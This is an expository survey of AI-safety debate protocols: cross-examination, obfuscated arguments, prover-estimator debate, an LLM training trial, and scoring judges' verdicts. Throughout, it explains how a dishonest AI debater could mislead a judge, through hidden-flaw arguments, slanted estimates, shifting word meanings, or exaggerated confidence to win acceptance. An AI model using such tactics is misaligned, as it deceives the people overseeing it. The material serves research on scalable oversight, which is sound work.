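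Alice might try to avoid being caught in a contradiction by answering unpredictably. But Bob can ask several copies of Alice, perhaps ten, that can't communicate with one another, and choose which answer to show the judge. If each copy picks one of the two meanings at random, at least one of the ten will almost certainly contradict whatever Alice says later. If the copies refuse to pick a meaning, Bob rephrases the question. If they still refuse, he shows the judge the refusal, which makes it hard for Alice to rely on a claim she wouldn't explain.

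To be safe, Alice has to settle every detail of her argument at the start, as if she had written it all out. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so the judge sees only the parts a debater quotes and doesn't have to read the rest.

Letting Bob choose among ten answers can put an honest Alice at a disadvantage. Even if each of her copies gives the intended answer 95% of the time, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of the ten gives a different answer, which a dishonest Bob could quote. Showing the judge all ten answers would reduce this risk.

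Barnes and colleagues also worry that training debaters this way could be unstable. A dishonest debater wants its copies to agree on a meaning that the opponent can't predict, but the opponent is a copy of the same system. They compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of identical players. Teammates have no secret way to coordinate, and they lose unless they make the same move. They suspect such a game has no stable solution.

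Cross-examination makes debate more powerful in theory. In the halving debates described earlier, Alice reports the state of a long calculation at its midpoint. If the full state would fill a thousand pages, the judge can read only a summary, and many states fit the same summary. Some follow correctly from the first half of the calculation and others lead correctly to Alice's result, but if her result is wrong, no state does both. Bob can't tell which half to dispute until he knows which state she means. With cross-examination, he can ask a copy of Alice about one detail of the state at a time.

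If the debaters have unlimited computing power, cross-examination extends the range of problems debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP. NEXP resembles NP, except that a solution may be far too long for anyone to write out. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, points out that no real system has unlimited power, so the practical difference may be very small. In the doubly-efficient debates of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, cross-examination also stops the judge's work from growing with the amount of memory the calculation uses.

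A debater whose terms are fixed can still choose what to emphasise. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) analyse the version of debate in which Alice estimates how many people would agree with each judgment. The judge tolerates small errors, so Alice can shade every estimate slightly in one direction and still win. They prove that over many rounds these small shifts can convey substantial information about something the judge never asked about. As a partial remedy, they propose checking recent estimates together for a persistent slant. The result is purely mathematical and does not show whether such shading would sway a human judge.

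### Why it is hard to try with people

Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that an organiser can copy a language model by running it again with the later messages removed. The organiser should also restore any private notes the model had written by then, or the copy will have to infer the meaning of its earlier messages from their text alone.

*Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* describes policy debate, a competitive format in which each speaker cross-examines an opponent once and is cross-examined once. People can't forget on request how the argument has gone, so the speaker answering can choose whichever meaning of a claim now suits them.

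Barnes and colleagues suggest two substitutes. In one, if Alice gives an answer that Bob didn't expect, the debate goes back to the statement he asked about. Alice commits to her answer, and Bob can choose his moves again. This relies on good faith, because a losing debater could keep sending the debate back.

In the other, each debater has a partner who waits outside. When Bob suspects that Alice has changed her meaning, her partner comes in, reads the debate only up to the original statement, along with any notes Alice made, and answers the same question she did. Bob's partner then guesses which answer came from Alice's partner, and Bob's team wins the debate if the guess is correct. A commenter pointed out that a team with less than an even chance of persuading the judge should always demand this, since a blind guess is right half the time. The researchers hadn't tested the scheme. In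 the later version, the partner simply answers the questions, which gives debaters a reason to leave clear notes.

There is little evidence that cross-examination works. Barnes and colleagues say it seemed to help in several practical examples, but they don't compare accuracy with and without it. AISI notes that more recent human debates, such as those in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), haven't used cross-examination, and it lists replicating the benefit in human experiments as open work. Nobody appears to have published such a test since. An experiment with AI debaters and human judges may be easier to run, because AI debaters can be copied and people can't.

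### Asking which answer is better

A claim can have a clear meaning and still be hard to judge true or false. Since France has no king, "The King of France is bald" could be considered false, or neither true nor false. The outcome of a debate could depend on the judge's view of this philosophical puzzle. Barnes and Christiano avoid this by having debaters answer questions and asking the judge which answer is better. If Alice says that the King of France is bald, Bob can answer that France has no king, which is a better answer whether the judge considers Alice's false or neither true nor false.

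The same approach helps with rough answers, because an honest debater can offer a more precise answer instead of arguing that the rough one is false. If Alice says a tub holds 100 litres and Bob says 98, the judge doesn't have to decide whether 100 is close enough to count as true. In each round, the debaters break the main question into smaller questions and answer them, and either may propose a different answer to one of the other's questions.

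As with assigned sides, however, a comparison produces a winner even when both answers are bad. The rules tell the judge to assume that one debater is perfectly honest. The judge can then accept anything the debaters agree on, and should rule against anyone caught lying or misleading. Looking for a single lie is much easier than weighing two whole cases. But if both debaters are dishonest, they may agree on something false and the judge will accept it. A debater may also lie in defence of the right answer. In a debate about a short story in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, the opponent exposed such a lie and the right answer lost.

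Barnes and colleagues reply that what happens between two liars doesn't affect the best strategy. If honesty beats every dishonest strategy more than half the time, a debater who wants to win should be honest. They concede this may not be enough for training. Early on, both debaters will probably be somewhat dishonest, and a judge who reliably rewards only complete honesty gives them no reason to lie less. A commenter suggests that the more blatant liar would usually get caught first, which would give both some incentive to improve. That depends on how severely judges punish lies about irrelevant details.

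When someone has to act on a single verdict, the "better" answer may just be the less bad one, so it would be sensible to ask the judge separately whether it is good enough to use.

### Holding debaters to one line of reasoning

AI debaters can also make a dispute unclear by moving towards the same position. Developers train models to be truthful, so a model assigned a false statement may make much the same claim as its opponent in different words. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tried to prevent this in debates about ten little-known scientific and technological developments.

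They tied each specific statement to a more general belief. In one debate, the true statement was that US policy in the 1970s constrained an existing market for supersonic aircraft, and the false one was that it focused on exploratory research. The debater defending the false statement had to argue throughout as if supersonic aircraft had never existed. They instructed each debater not to use any argument that assumed the opposing belief, even if the model would otherwise treat that belief as true.

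Requiring a debater to keep the same overall position takes only a few lines in a prompt, but it doesn't fix the meaning of each word. A debater could keep to the true position and still use "market" to mean passenger flights in one round and orders for aircraft in the next. Carro and colleagues imposed this requirement in both debate and consultancy, so their comparison of the two doesn't show how much difference the requirement made.

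### Signs that a dispute is about words

The most direct check is to run the debate again from the same point, have Bob dispute a different step, and compare Alice's two defences. If the same term means different things in each, her argument depends on that change in meaning. With AI debaters, this takes only another round or two, and someone other than the judge can compare the defences. Asking several copies of a debater the same question takes even less work, and widely differing answers suggest that the term has no fixed meaning.

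Another sign is that the debaters accept the same facts but keep disagreeing. Alice and Bob could agree on every figure for the ice and the air and still argue about whether "displacement" had increased. The organiser can ask them to restate their claims without that word. Either they find that they no longer disagree, or Alice has to say that the ice and air together take up more space than before, which the judge can check.

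Judges may notice the problem themselves. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, one judge ended a debate that seemed to be "devolving into semantics". The judge saw nothing new in the latest argument, and one debater was using a single character's motives to answer a question about the benefits of becoming a changeling in general. The judge gave the other answer a 90% chance of being right, and it was right. A debater who repeats a point while quietly changing the scope of the question is worth interrupting.

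*Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) describes a scheme in which challengers must label each objection. The available labels include one for a definition that is too broad and one for a definition that is too narrow. If most of the objections in a debate carry one of these two labels, the debaters are arguing about a definition.

Two honest debaters can read an ambiguous original question differently, so Barnes and Christiano added a "question-definer", who explains what the question means without seeing the debate or the correct answer. This person should know no more physics than the judge. A question-definer is less useful when the dispute is about what a word means. For example, if a firm and its supplier disagree about whether an email counts as written notice, the debaters have to argue from the contract and the law about which definition applies.

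## When nobody can find the flaw in a long argument

Cross-examination forces Alice to say what she means, which is enough if Bob knows what is wrong with her argument. Sometimes, though, every term is clear and Bob is sure her conclusion is false, but he can't tell which step is wrong.

Barnes and Christiano use the term "obfuscated argument" for a long argument whose conclusion both debaters know to be false. A small number of wrong steps, perhaps only one, make it invalid, but it has so many steps that checking a few at random would probably miss them. Neither debater knows where the wrong steps are, so an honest opponent can say only that any particular step has a small chance of being wrong.

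An argument can be long without being obfuscated. Counting the primes below a million takes many steps, but Bob can do it himself and see where Alice went wrong. Vague and ambiguous arguments are different too, since every step of an obfuscated argument can be precise. And if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't, giving Bob her knowledge would fix the debate, whereas it wouldn't help him with an obfuscated argument.

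### How the problem came up

Irving and others had long suspected that debating well might take more computation than the debaters could manage. Barnes and Christiano found that people run into this problem when they debate physics in ordinary language. Even after the team added rules against evasion and shifting meanings, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. As far as the researchers could tell, this was possible for every physics question they had been studying.

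The researchers published argument trees for three of the questions, including one about a train on a circular track and one about a ball on a string. At the early branches, they couldn't tell which half contained the mistake, and they knew of no easier way to find it than checking every claim. They hadn't systematically asked other experts to try, so the flaws may have been easier to find than they thought.

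Their simplest example is about RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. Alice says it is prime, though both debaters know it isn't, because quick tests can show that a number has factors without finding them. She picks some number *X* and claims that, apart from 1 and itself, RSA-2048 has no factor below *X* and none above it. At least one of these claims is wrong. But if Bob could reliably tell which, he could keep narrowing the range until he found a factor, and a widely used form of encryption relies on it being infeasible to factor numbers like this.

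Alice doesn't need a famous hard problem to do this. Suppose she wants to defend a false claim, *F*. She picks an unrelated statement, *A*, that neither debater can settle and that seems as likely to be true as false. Then she makes two claims:

- *A* is true.
- If *A* is true, then *F* is true.

The first claim is wrong if *A* is false, and the second is wrong if *A* is true. Bob therefore knows that exactly one of them is wrong, but he can't tell which without working out whether *A* is true.

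Alice can split each of these claims again. To defend a claim *C*, she picks another toss-up, *B*, and makes two new claims, first that *B* implies *C*, and second that if *B* implies *C*, then *C* is true. In formal logic, "*B* implies *C*" is false only when *B* is true and *C* is false. So if *C* is true, both new claims are true. If *C* is false, exactly one of them is false, and which one depends on whether *B* is true. After seven rounds of splitting there are 2⁷ = 128 claims, and only one is false. To find it, Bob would have to settle seven toss-ups in a row.

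In an ordinary debate, Alice would look for a claim that an honest debater might plausibly make. It should be substantial enough to support her answer, probably true if her answer is right, and about equally likely to be true or false if her answer is wrong. After enough rounds, she is either defending something true or relying on many useful falsehoods that nobody has caught.

### One wrong step in a hundred

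Suppose Alice's argument has 100 steps and one of them is wrong. If Bob has no idea which, he challenges one at random and has a 1 in 100 chance of finding the error. Alice therefore wins 99 debates out of 100 with a false argument, only one fewer than she would win with a sound one.

That difference is too small for the judge to use. Suppose a judge sees 200 arguments of this length, of which 100 are sound and 100 have one wrong step. The judge checks the same number of randomly chosen steps in each argument, without error. On average, the results would be as follows.

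| Steps checked per argument | False arguments that survive | Share of surviving arguments that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 50% |
| 50 | 50 | 33% |
| 90 | 10 | 9% |
| 99 | 1 | 1% |

If the judge checks one step and accepts every argument that survives, half of the accepted arguments are false. If the judge instead rejects every long argument in which Bob says there must be a mistake somewhere, the judge would reject all 100 sound arguments along with the false ones, because a dishonest Bob can say this about a sound argument too. Checking nearly every step works, but then the debate saves hardly any effort.

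The difference is even harder to see when the judge makes mistakes. If the judge gets 5% of steps wrong, an honest Alice wins 95% of her debates and a dishonest one wins 94.1%, so it would take thousands of debates to tell them apart.

Honest arguments can be just as long and delicate. Barnes and Christiano partly wrote out two for their physics questions, as trees of claims. Each tree had about 30 claims when it was less than half complete. Where the trees ended, the two debaters' probabilities differed by at most about four percentage points, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater. They thought this was probably too much to expect of a judge.

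An honest debater might reply that the opponent would have found any mistake by now. This is a good reply in the RSA example, because checking the proof that the quick test works is far easier than factoring the number. If nobody has found a mistake in the proof, that is some evidence that it is correct. For this reason, Barnes and Christiano don't expect the RSA example itself to defeat debate.

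The reply is much weaker when the honest debater can't explain why a mistake would be easy to find. An experienced physicist may feel that one way of setting up a problem is clean and another is likely to go wrong, but a feeling based on hundreds of past problems is hard to defend to a layperson. An expert can often be 90% sure of an answer without being able to write an argument that would justify that confidence to someone who has to check every step.

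Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust a long argument only if a random search would have a reasonable chance of finding a flaw. The argument must either be short enough to search or have so much support that many of its steps would have to be wrong for its conclusion to be false.

### Setting Alice a problem with a known answer

Another possible defence is for Bob to show that Alice can't answer the kind of question her argument relies on. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains how this could work with factoring. Bob multiplies two large primes he has chosen, then asks a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in a certain range. If she confidently says no when he knows there is one, he has shown that her confidence about RSA-2048 can't be trusted either.

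This works because it is easy to make a factoring problem with a known answer. For some other problems, including certain puzzles based on cryptographic hash functions, it is infeasible to make a problem together with its solution. A copy of Alice could also say that she doesn't know. Bob would then have to show that his problem was no harder than hers, and the researchers did not know how to define this precisely enough to prove anything.

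### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras took a different approach in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). Bob no longer has to say which step is wrong. He only has to say how likely each one is to be right, and Alice has to show that he is mistaken. Alice is the "prover" and Bob is the "estimator". In the revised version of July 2026, a debate goes like this:

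1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question. Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She also breaks the claim into smaller claims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the smaller claims. He can also say how they are connected, for example that exactly one of them is false.
4. A computer checks whether Bob's new probabilities fit his old one. It does this by drawing a true or false value for each smaller claim, using his probabilities, and working out what they would imply about the larger claim. On average, Alice gains in proportion to the discrepancy if it is in the direction she named and loses the same amount if it is in the other direction.
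5. Alice picks a smaller claim whose probability she thinks is wrong, and they go back to step 2 with that claim.
6. When the claim is small enough, the judge decides whether it is true. The organiser compares this verdict with Bob's last probability and scores Alice in the same way.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The stakes rise by a fixed factor each round, so the judge's verdict, which comes last, counts the most. Alice can also earn a small reward at the start, and her chance of getting it equals the probability Bob assigns to her answer.

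Suppose the last round of the earlier false argument with 100 steps is worth up to 100 points. Bob knows the conclusion is false, so he gives it a probability of zero and Alice doesn't get the starting reward. He gives each step a 99% chance of being true and says that exactly one is false. These answers are consistent, because an argument with one false step always fails. If he had treated the steps as independent, his figures would have implied a 37% chance that all 100 were true, and Alice could have won points for the discrepancy.

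Alice picks a step and says that 99% is too low. In 99 debates out of 100, the judge finds that the step is true and she gains 1 point. In the remaining debate, it is the false step and she loses 99 points, so on average she gains nothing. If she says that 99% is too high, her gains and losses swap and the average is still zero. She can gain on average only by knowing something about a step that Bob doesn't.

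In a reply to a comment on the method, Irving stressed that Bob must therefore know roughly what Alice knows. This is a reasonable assumption if they are copies of the same model, but a much stronger Alice could build arguments that Bob could not estimate well.

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, compare an obfuscated argument to a program written as one enormous function. The program almost certainly has bugs, but neither the programmer nor the reviewer knows where. The reviewer would be stuck if they had to point to a bug, but if they can just say "I doubt this works", the programmer is under pressure to supply better evidence, such as tests of each part.

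### Why the argument has to be stable

A dishonest Bob can also express doubts about a true argument. Whether this works depends on how much the conclusion relies on each part.

Suppose Alice says that most of a nine-member committee supports a plan, and in fact all nine do. To deny this, Bob has to say that at least five members don't support it, which means giving at least one member a 56% or higher chance of not supporting it. Alice picks that member, the judge confirms that the member supports the plan, and Bob loses at least 56 points.

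Suppose Alice says that none of the nine people who handled a blood sample on its way to the laboratory tampered with it. Bob says that exactly one of them did, and that each has an 11% chance of being the culprit. Even if Alice knows that all nine are innocent, she can only show that Bob's estimate for any one person is off by 11 percentage points.

In the theorem, a number, ρ, measures this difference. An argument is ρ-stable if errors of up to ε in the probabilities of the smaller claims have at most a ρ × ε chance of changing the conclusion. For the committee, ρ is 1.8, so if each member has up to a 10% chance of not supporting the plan, the plan has at most an 18% chance of lacking a majority. For the blood sample, ρ is 9, so a 10% doubt about each person could add up to a 90% chance of tampering.

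The theorem guarantees Alice a minimum average reward, whatever Bob does, if she knows the right answer, can break her argument into ρ-stable parts and can answer every smaller question correctly. It also guarantees that, whatever strategy Alice uses, Bob has one that limits her average reward to roughly that minimum multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly. Answering correctly is therefore her best way to earn rewards, provided that Bob plays well and her arguments are stable. Bob's protection against false arguments doesn't depend on stability, but if Alice's argument is unstable, she risks getting no credit for being right.

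If there are *d* levels of smaller claims, the fixed amount is 1/ρ^(*d*+1) of the final stake. In the earlier tree, each claim rests on five smaller ones, for six levels. If any three of the five are enough, ρ is 5/3 and an honest Alice is guaranteed about 2.8 points out of 100. If all five are necessary, ρ is 5 and she is guaranteed only about 0.001 points, which would be almost impossible to detect in training.

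The theorem describes averages over many questions, so it doesn't guarantee the right verdict in any particular debate. In one version, if training reaches a suitable equilibrium, Alice answers more than 95% of questions correctly. In the tree where three claims out of five are enough, this result requires her to have stable arguments that she fully understands for all but about 3 questions in 10,000. The organiser can at least monitor her average reward. If it stays below what an honest Alice would earn, either she isn't answering correctly or she can't find stable arguments.

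Bob's strategy may also require a lot of computation. The paper describes the extra computation as modest, but this assumes that each claim has only a few parts. The bound includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of parts. This factor is 32,768 for five parts and about a billion for ten. The proof also constructs Bob's strategy using the true answers, which nobody would have in practice. It shows that a good strategy exists, but training would still have to find one.

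The July 2026 version corrects an error in the original theorem, which defined stability using the probability of each smaller claim given the others. The corrected theorem uses the probability of each claim on its own.

The random picking that Li and colleagues analysed is part of a simpler method for the same class of arguments. If Bob first shows that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, she loses immediately. Otherwise, he picks at random, favouring the claims that matter most to the conclusion. His best strategy doesn't depend on Alice's, which should make training easier. The guarantee also holds for each question, as long as the organiser repeats the debate enough times. But Alice would still lose the debate about the blood sample, even if nobody had touched it.

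The main objection to both methods is that an honest debater who has only a delicate argument still loses. Barnes, commenting on the post by Brown-Cohen and Irving, praised the mathematics but said she didn't think the protocol solved her original examples. It was always possible to reject every suspicious argument, but difficult to do so without also rejecting honest arguments that look the same.

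### The first trial with language models

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) report the first attempt to train language models with prover-estimator debate. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages often several thousand words long. Each debate began with the claim that a certain answer was correct. The prover broke this claim into smaller ones, the estimator gave each a probability, and the prover chose which one to pursue.

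Both debaters started as copies of a Llama model with one billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. More capable models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, replaced the human judge. They checked each final claim several times and decided by majority vote whether it was true.

The researchers penalised the estimator by the square of the difference between its probability and the judge's verdict. For a claim judged true, an estimate of 50% brought a penalty of 0.25, and an estimate of 90% brought a penalty of 0.01. They rewarded the prover for finding claims that the estimator had misjudged and for breaking problems down in ways that led to the right answer. They updated the estimator every round and the prover only every fifth round, so that the estimator had time to adapt.

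Neither the estimator nor the prover learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its errors fluctuated without steadily shrinking. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour hardly differed from the original model's. Versions with three and eight billion parameters also showed no clear progress. The largest took four days to train for 120 rounds.

A sample debate from the three-billion-parameter version suggests why. The prover's smaller claims had little to do with the larger ones they were supposed to support. The estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level, even though it had access to the passage.

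Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what models learn from training. They describe a vicious circle in which badly chosen claims lead to unreliable verdicts, and the estimator learns little from those verdicts. The prover then has no consistent mistakes to exploit and no reason to choose better claims. They think the problem is structural, not just a result of using small models.

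Their experiment can't establish this, because the models struggled with basic parts of the task. The estimator's job was also easier than in the theory, where it learns only from the outcome of the debate and isn't told whether each smaller claim was true. The debates were short, and none tested the models on arguments with deliberately hidden flaws. The results suggest that the protocol may be hard to train, but they are little evidence of whether it would stop obfuscated arguments if the training worked. Guan and Hou suggest starting with claims that a computer can check exactly, then training the estimator on its own until its probabilities are good, and only then letting the two compete.

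### What human judges would have to do

Nobody appears to have published a trial of prover-estimator debate with human judges. In 2025, Irving said he hoped to see more debate experiments with people and more sets of questions designed to reveal obfuscated arguments.

In the 2025 post's version of the protocol, the judge had to decide in every round whether Bob's probabilities were consistent. In the revised version, a computer can check this once everyone has agreed how the smaller claims support the larger one, so the judge only has to settle the last claim.

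But that verdict has to be very accurate. Suppose the last claim is true and Bob says so with certainty. If the judge wrongly rejects it 5% of the time, Alice can gain an average of 5 points by saying that Bob's probability is too high. This is more than the 2.8 points that an honest Alice was guaranteed in the six-level tree. Bob would have to learn to predict both the truth and the judge's mistakes, and the theorem doesn't cover this.

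### How common such arguments are likely to be

The physics debates are the best evidence that obfuscated arguments arise in practice, but they involved a small group of people and a single kind of question. Barnes now thinks it plausible that her recipe doesn't work for every false claim. Alice has to spread the suspicion over many steps so that no step stands out, and debaters often know enough about a subject to see which part of an argument looks wrong. Barnes also thinks the honest debaters might have done better if they had relied more on independent lines of evidence.

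An AI can produce an obfuscated argument without intending to deceive. In a talk summarised in *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), Aleksandr Bowkis of AISI warned that even well-intentioned AI research agents can produce plausible but wrong work whose errors neither people nor other agents easily detect. Mathematicians have also believed incorrect proofs for years. If an AI system produces a long analysis with one mistake that it hasn't noticed, a critic may doubt the result but be unable to say why.

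Weaker forms of the problem are probably common. One of the researchers behind *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of a question that asks for the best of something. Alice offers the best answer she has found, knowing that more work would probably turn up a better one. Bob can often win if he has more time or computing power than Alice. A moderate amount of extra computation wouldn't help him with RSA-2048, because he would find nothing useful until he found a factor.

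How much a hidden flaw matters depends on the question. Whether a drug works usually depends on many studies, and one bad study seldom changes the conclusion. A program is secure only if none of its parts lets an attacker in, so one mistake in thousands of lines can make it insecure. One mistake can also invalidate a long mathematical proof, but debaters could write the proof in a language such as Lean, which lets a computer check every step. The hardest cases are probably arguments that depend on every step and that no computer can check, such as a safety case for a complicated machine.

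Some knowledge may not come with a stable argument. A model that has learned a language only by reading large amounts of text might translate it well but have no short list of reasons that would convince someone who doesn't know the language. Jacob Pfau, a researcher who works on debate, proposes measuring how often this happens by having debaters argue over whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another. Only the debaters would see the proof. A dishonest debater could describe a different proof that is also correct, so the honest one would have to argue from a sense of which proof a textbook would naturally use.

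Existing experiments don't show how often a flaw in a long argument goes unfound. Irving considers most experiments since 2018 too weak to have detected the problem. Barnes would prefer experiments that test whether well-trained judges who study each case closely almost always reach the right answer, rather than whether they slightly outperform a comparison group.

The organiser of a debate can still look for signs that a long argument hides a flaw. The clearest is that Bob, who is attacking the argument, is almost certain that the conclusion is false but finds no step more doubtful than the others. If several copies of Bob must each name the wrong step and they all choose different ones, they are probably guessing. The organiser can also give Bob more computing power and see whether the verdict changes. None of this proves that Alice is wrong, since a dishonest Bob could pretend to be in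 the same position. But Alice needs only one stable argument, so the organiser can ask her for a different one, with enough separate support that no single mistake would overturn it. If she can't provide one, somebody has to check every step or leave the question open.

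## Turning a judged argument into a score

A judge who reads an argument carefully can still produce a misleading score, because the score also depends on what the organiser asked, how the judge had to express the answer, and how the organiser combined it with other answers.

### Which question the judge answers

The organiser can ask the judge who argued better, whether the claim is true, or how good the argument is. In the example of the firm that wants to leave its supply contract in March, the system might correctly answer the critic by citing clause 22, which waives the notice period. The judge might also know that the contract can't end before its second anniversary in June, which neither side mentions. The judge should then name the system if asked who argued better, but say no if asked whether the firm can leave in March.

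In competitive debating, judges decide who won the debate. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues note in *A Data Blueprint for Adjudicating AI Debate* that formal competitions tell judges to set aside their own expertise and go by the evidence presented. They recommend recording the judge's reasons along with the winner, so that others can check the judge's reasoning. Someone who has to act on the answer needs to know whether it is correct, and should let judges use what they know. Elasky and colleagues also had their judge decide whether the proposed answer was correct, because they wanted a label for rewarding the answer itself.

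A mark for quality is harder to interpret. In *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025), evaluating a debate speech means considering the strength and relevance of its arguments, its coherence and organisation, and its style and tone. A speech could do well on most of these and still defend something false.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) found in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* that better arguments can even win less often. They started with 300 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, such as whether a scientist should keep working on a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. They put each question to four AI models several times in different words, kept the 145 questions on which each model's answers were consistent, and took those answers to be the model's beliefs. The models then debated one another, sometimes arguing for what they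 believed and sometimes against it, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, picked the winners.

All four models were more persuasive when they argued for their own beliefs. The researchers then had another model, GPT-5-chat, compare individual arguments that the same debater had written for opposite sides of a question. It tended to rate the arguments against the debater's beliefs as clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also cited more evidence and attacked the other side more. Scoring these debates by argument quality would therefore have favoured the positions that the judge found less persuasive.

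Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes more effort and so produces more elaborate arguments, though they aren't sure this applies to AI. The judge's own opinions may also explain part of the result. Haiku chose the same side in about 85% of the debates on a given question, regardless of who was arguing. If it shared the debaters' beliefs, they would win more often when defending those beliefs, however well they argued. The two comparisons also used different judges. Because the questions have no agreed answers, the experiment can't show whether winning or argument quality is the better guide to truth.

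Wins depend partly on how the organiser arranged the debate. When the debaters spoke in turn, the second speaker won far more than half the debates in five of the six pairings of models. When the researchers described a judge who disagreed with a model and let the model choose its side, it often switched to the side the judge seemed to favour. Without that description, the model rarely chose to argue against its own belief.

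Researchers often turn wins into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. If two debaters have ratings *E*₁ and *E*₂, the first should win with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400)).

OpenAI's o3 had a rating of 111 in these debates and Claude Sonnet 4 had 13, so o3 should win about 64% of debates between them. The rating measures how persuasive o3 is, so the organiser can't use it to decide whether to believe what o3 said in any particular debate.

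### A verdict or a probability

A yes-or-no verdict is the same whether the judge is 51% or 99% sure. The organiser can ask for a probability instead, but then needs a way to score it once the right answer is known.

The obvious scoring rule, which penalises judges by the difference between their probability and the outcome (1 for a true claim, 0 for a false one), encourages them to exaggerate. A judge who thinks a claim is 70% likely to be true would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70%, but only 0.30 for saying 100%.

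The Brier score fixes this by squaring the difference:

(report − outcome)².

Lower scores are better. The same judge now does best by telling the truth.

| Probability reported | Penalty if the claim is true | Penalty if it is false | Average penalty the judge expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

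A judge who believes *p* and reports *r* expects a penalty of (*r* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The judge can't change the second term, and the first is zero only if *r* equals *p*, so reporting *p* minimizes the expected penalty. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) defines a "strictly proper" scoring rule as one under which the true belief is always the single best report.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* scored its human judges with a different strictly proper rule. A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they assigned to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each time they prolonged the debate. Assigning 99% to the right answer scored about −0.01, 50% scored −1, and 1% scored about −6.6. Unlike a Brier penalty, which cannot exceed 1, this penalty has no limit, so one very overconfident mistake can outweigh many good judgments. The judges could see what they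 would score under either answer before they committed to a probability.

The penalty for extra rounds gives judges a reason to stop once they have little left to learn. A judge who is already 99.5% sure should always stop, because the gain from complete certainty would be smaller than the penalty for another round. But some judges stopped too soon, perhaps encouraged by the penalty. In a third of the mistaken verdicts, the judge had ended the debate after one round or straight after changing sides, so the debaters never had a chance to answer the judge's final reasoning.

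A Brier score reflects both calibration and what *Proper Calibeating* (2026) calls refinement, which is roughly how well the judge separates true claims from false ones. If half the claims in a test are true, a judge who says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated but useless, and scores 0.25. A judge who is 90% sure of every verdict and right 90% of the time scores 0.09. An equally accurate judge who always claims to be certain scores 0.10, which is only slightly worse, so a good Brier score doesn't rule out overconfidence.

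Always answering 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25, which is a useful benchmark. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges scored 0.272 before a debate, slightly worse than the benchmark, and 0.231 after it, slightly better. With consultancy, their scores worsened from 0.266 to 0.335, and they were especially overconfident when they felt most sure. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) reports that Brier scores varied less among its 21 human judges in debate than in consultancy, mainly because the judges' scores differed so much when a consultant argued for the wrong answer.

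The organiser needs to know the right answer to calculate any of these scores. If nobody can check the answer to a question, judges have to practise on questions whose answers are known, and the organiser has to hope that the judges' good habits carry over.

### When an honest report costs something

A proper scoring rule can stop rewarding honesty if the report also affects a decision the reporter cares about. Suppose an AI system reports how likely its answer is to be right, and the organiser accepts every answer with a reported probability of at least 70%. The system receives a Brier penalty and gets a bonus of 0.04 if the organiser accepts its answer. If it believes its answer is 60% likely to be right, reporting 70% instead of 60% raises its expected penalty from 0.24 to 0.25 but secures the bonus, so it does better by exaggerating.

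*The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) proves that this conflict is inherent in the problem, but that a suitable cut-off can still sort systems as if the organiser could see their beliefs. In this example, the bonus makes it worthwhile for a system to exaggerate its confidence by up to 20 percentage points. If the organiser raises the cut-off to 90%, only systems that believe their answer is at least 70% likely to be right will report 90%. The organiser then accepts the intended answers, but shouldn't read the reported 90% as a probability.

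Other scores between 0 and 1 can also be mistaken for probabilities. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) uses small classifiers to score an AI system's reasoning. Training gives extra weight to the rarer kind of example to help the classifiers learn from it, and this shifts all the scores. Reasoning with a higher score is still more likely to be in the target class, but a score of 0.9 doesn't mean a 90% chance. The paper therefore reports no Brier score and warns that anyone who needs probabilities would have to add a calibration step and test it separately.

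AI judges that state probabilities outright need the same check. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation* (2026) had several models estimate the probability that attempts at programming problems would be accepted. All of them returned valid probabilities, but these differed from the actual acceptance rates by an average of about 5 to 37 percentage points, depending on the judge and the set-up. The researchers also edited programs without changing what the programs did. The judge that was best at telling good attempts from bad ones lowered its score noticeably for 27 of 180 such edits, while the worst did so for only 1 of 129. An organiser who compares judges only by accuracy would miss this instability.

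### Multiplying the steps or taking the weakest

Scoring an argument tree requires combining the judges' scores for its parts. If the conclusion depends on every step and the steps are independent, the probability that all the steps are right is the product of their individual probabilities.

The result is extremely sensitive to small differences. Suppose an argument has 20 necessary steps.

| Chance that each step is right | Chance that all 20 are right, if independent | Lowest possible chance | Highest possible chance |
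|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 82% | 80% | 99% |
| 97% | 54% | 40% | 97% |
| 95% | 36% | 0% | 95% |

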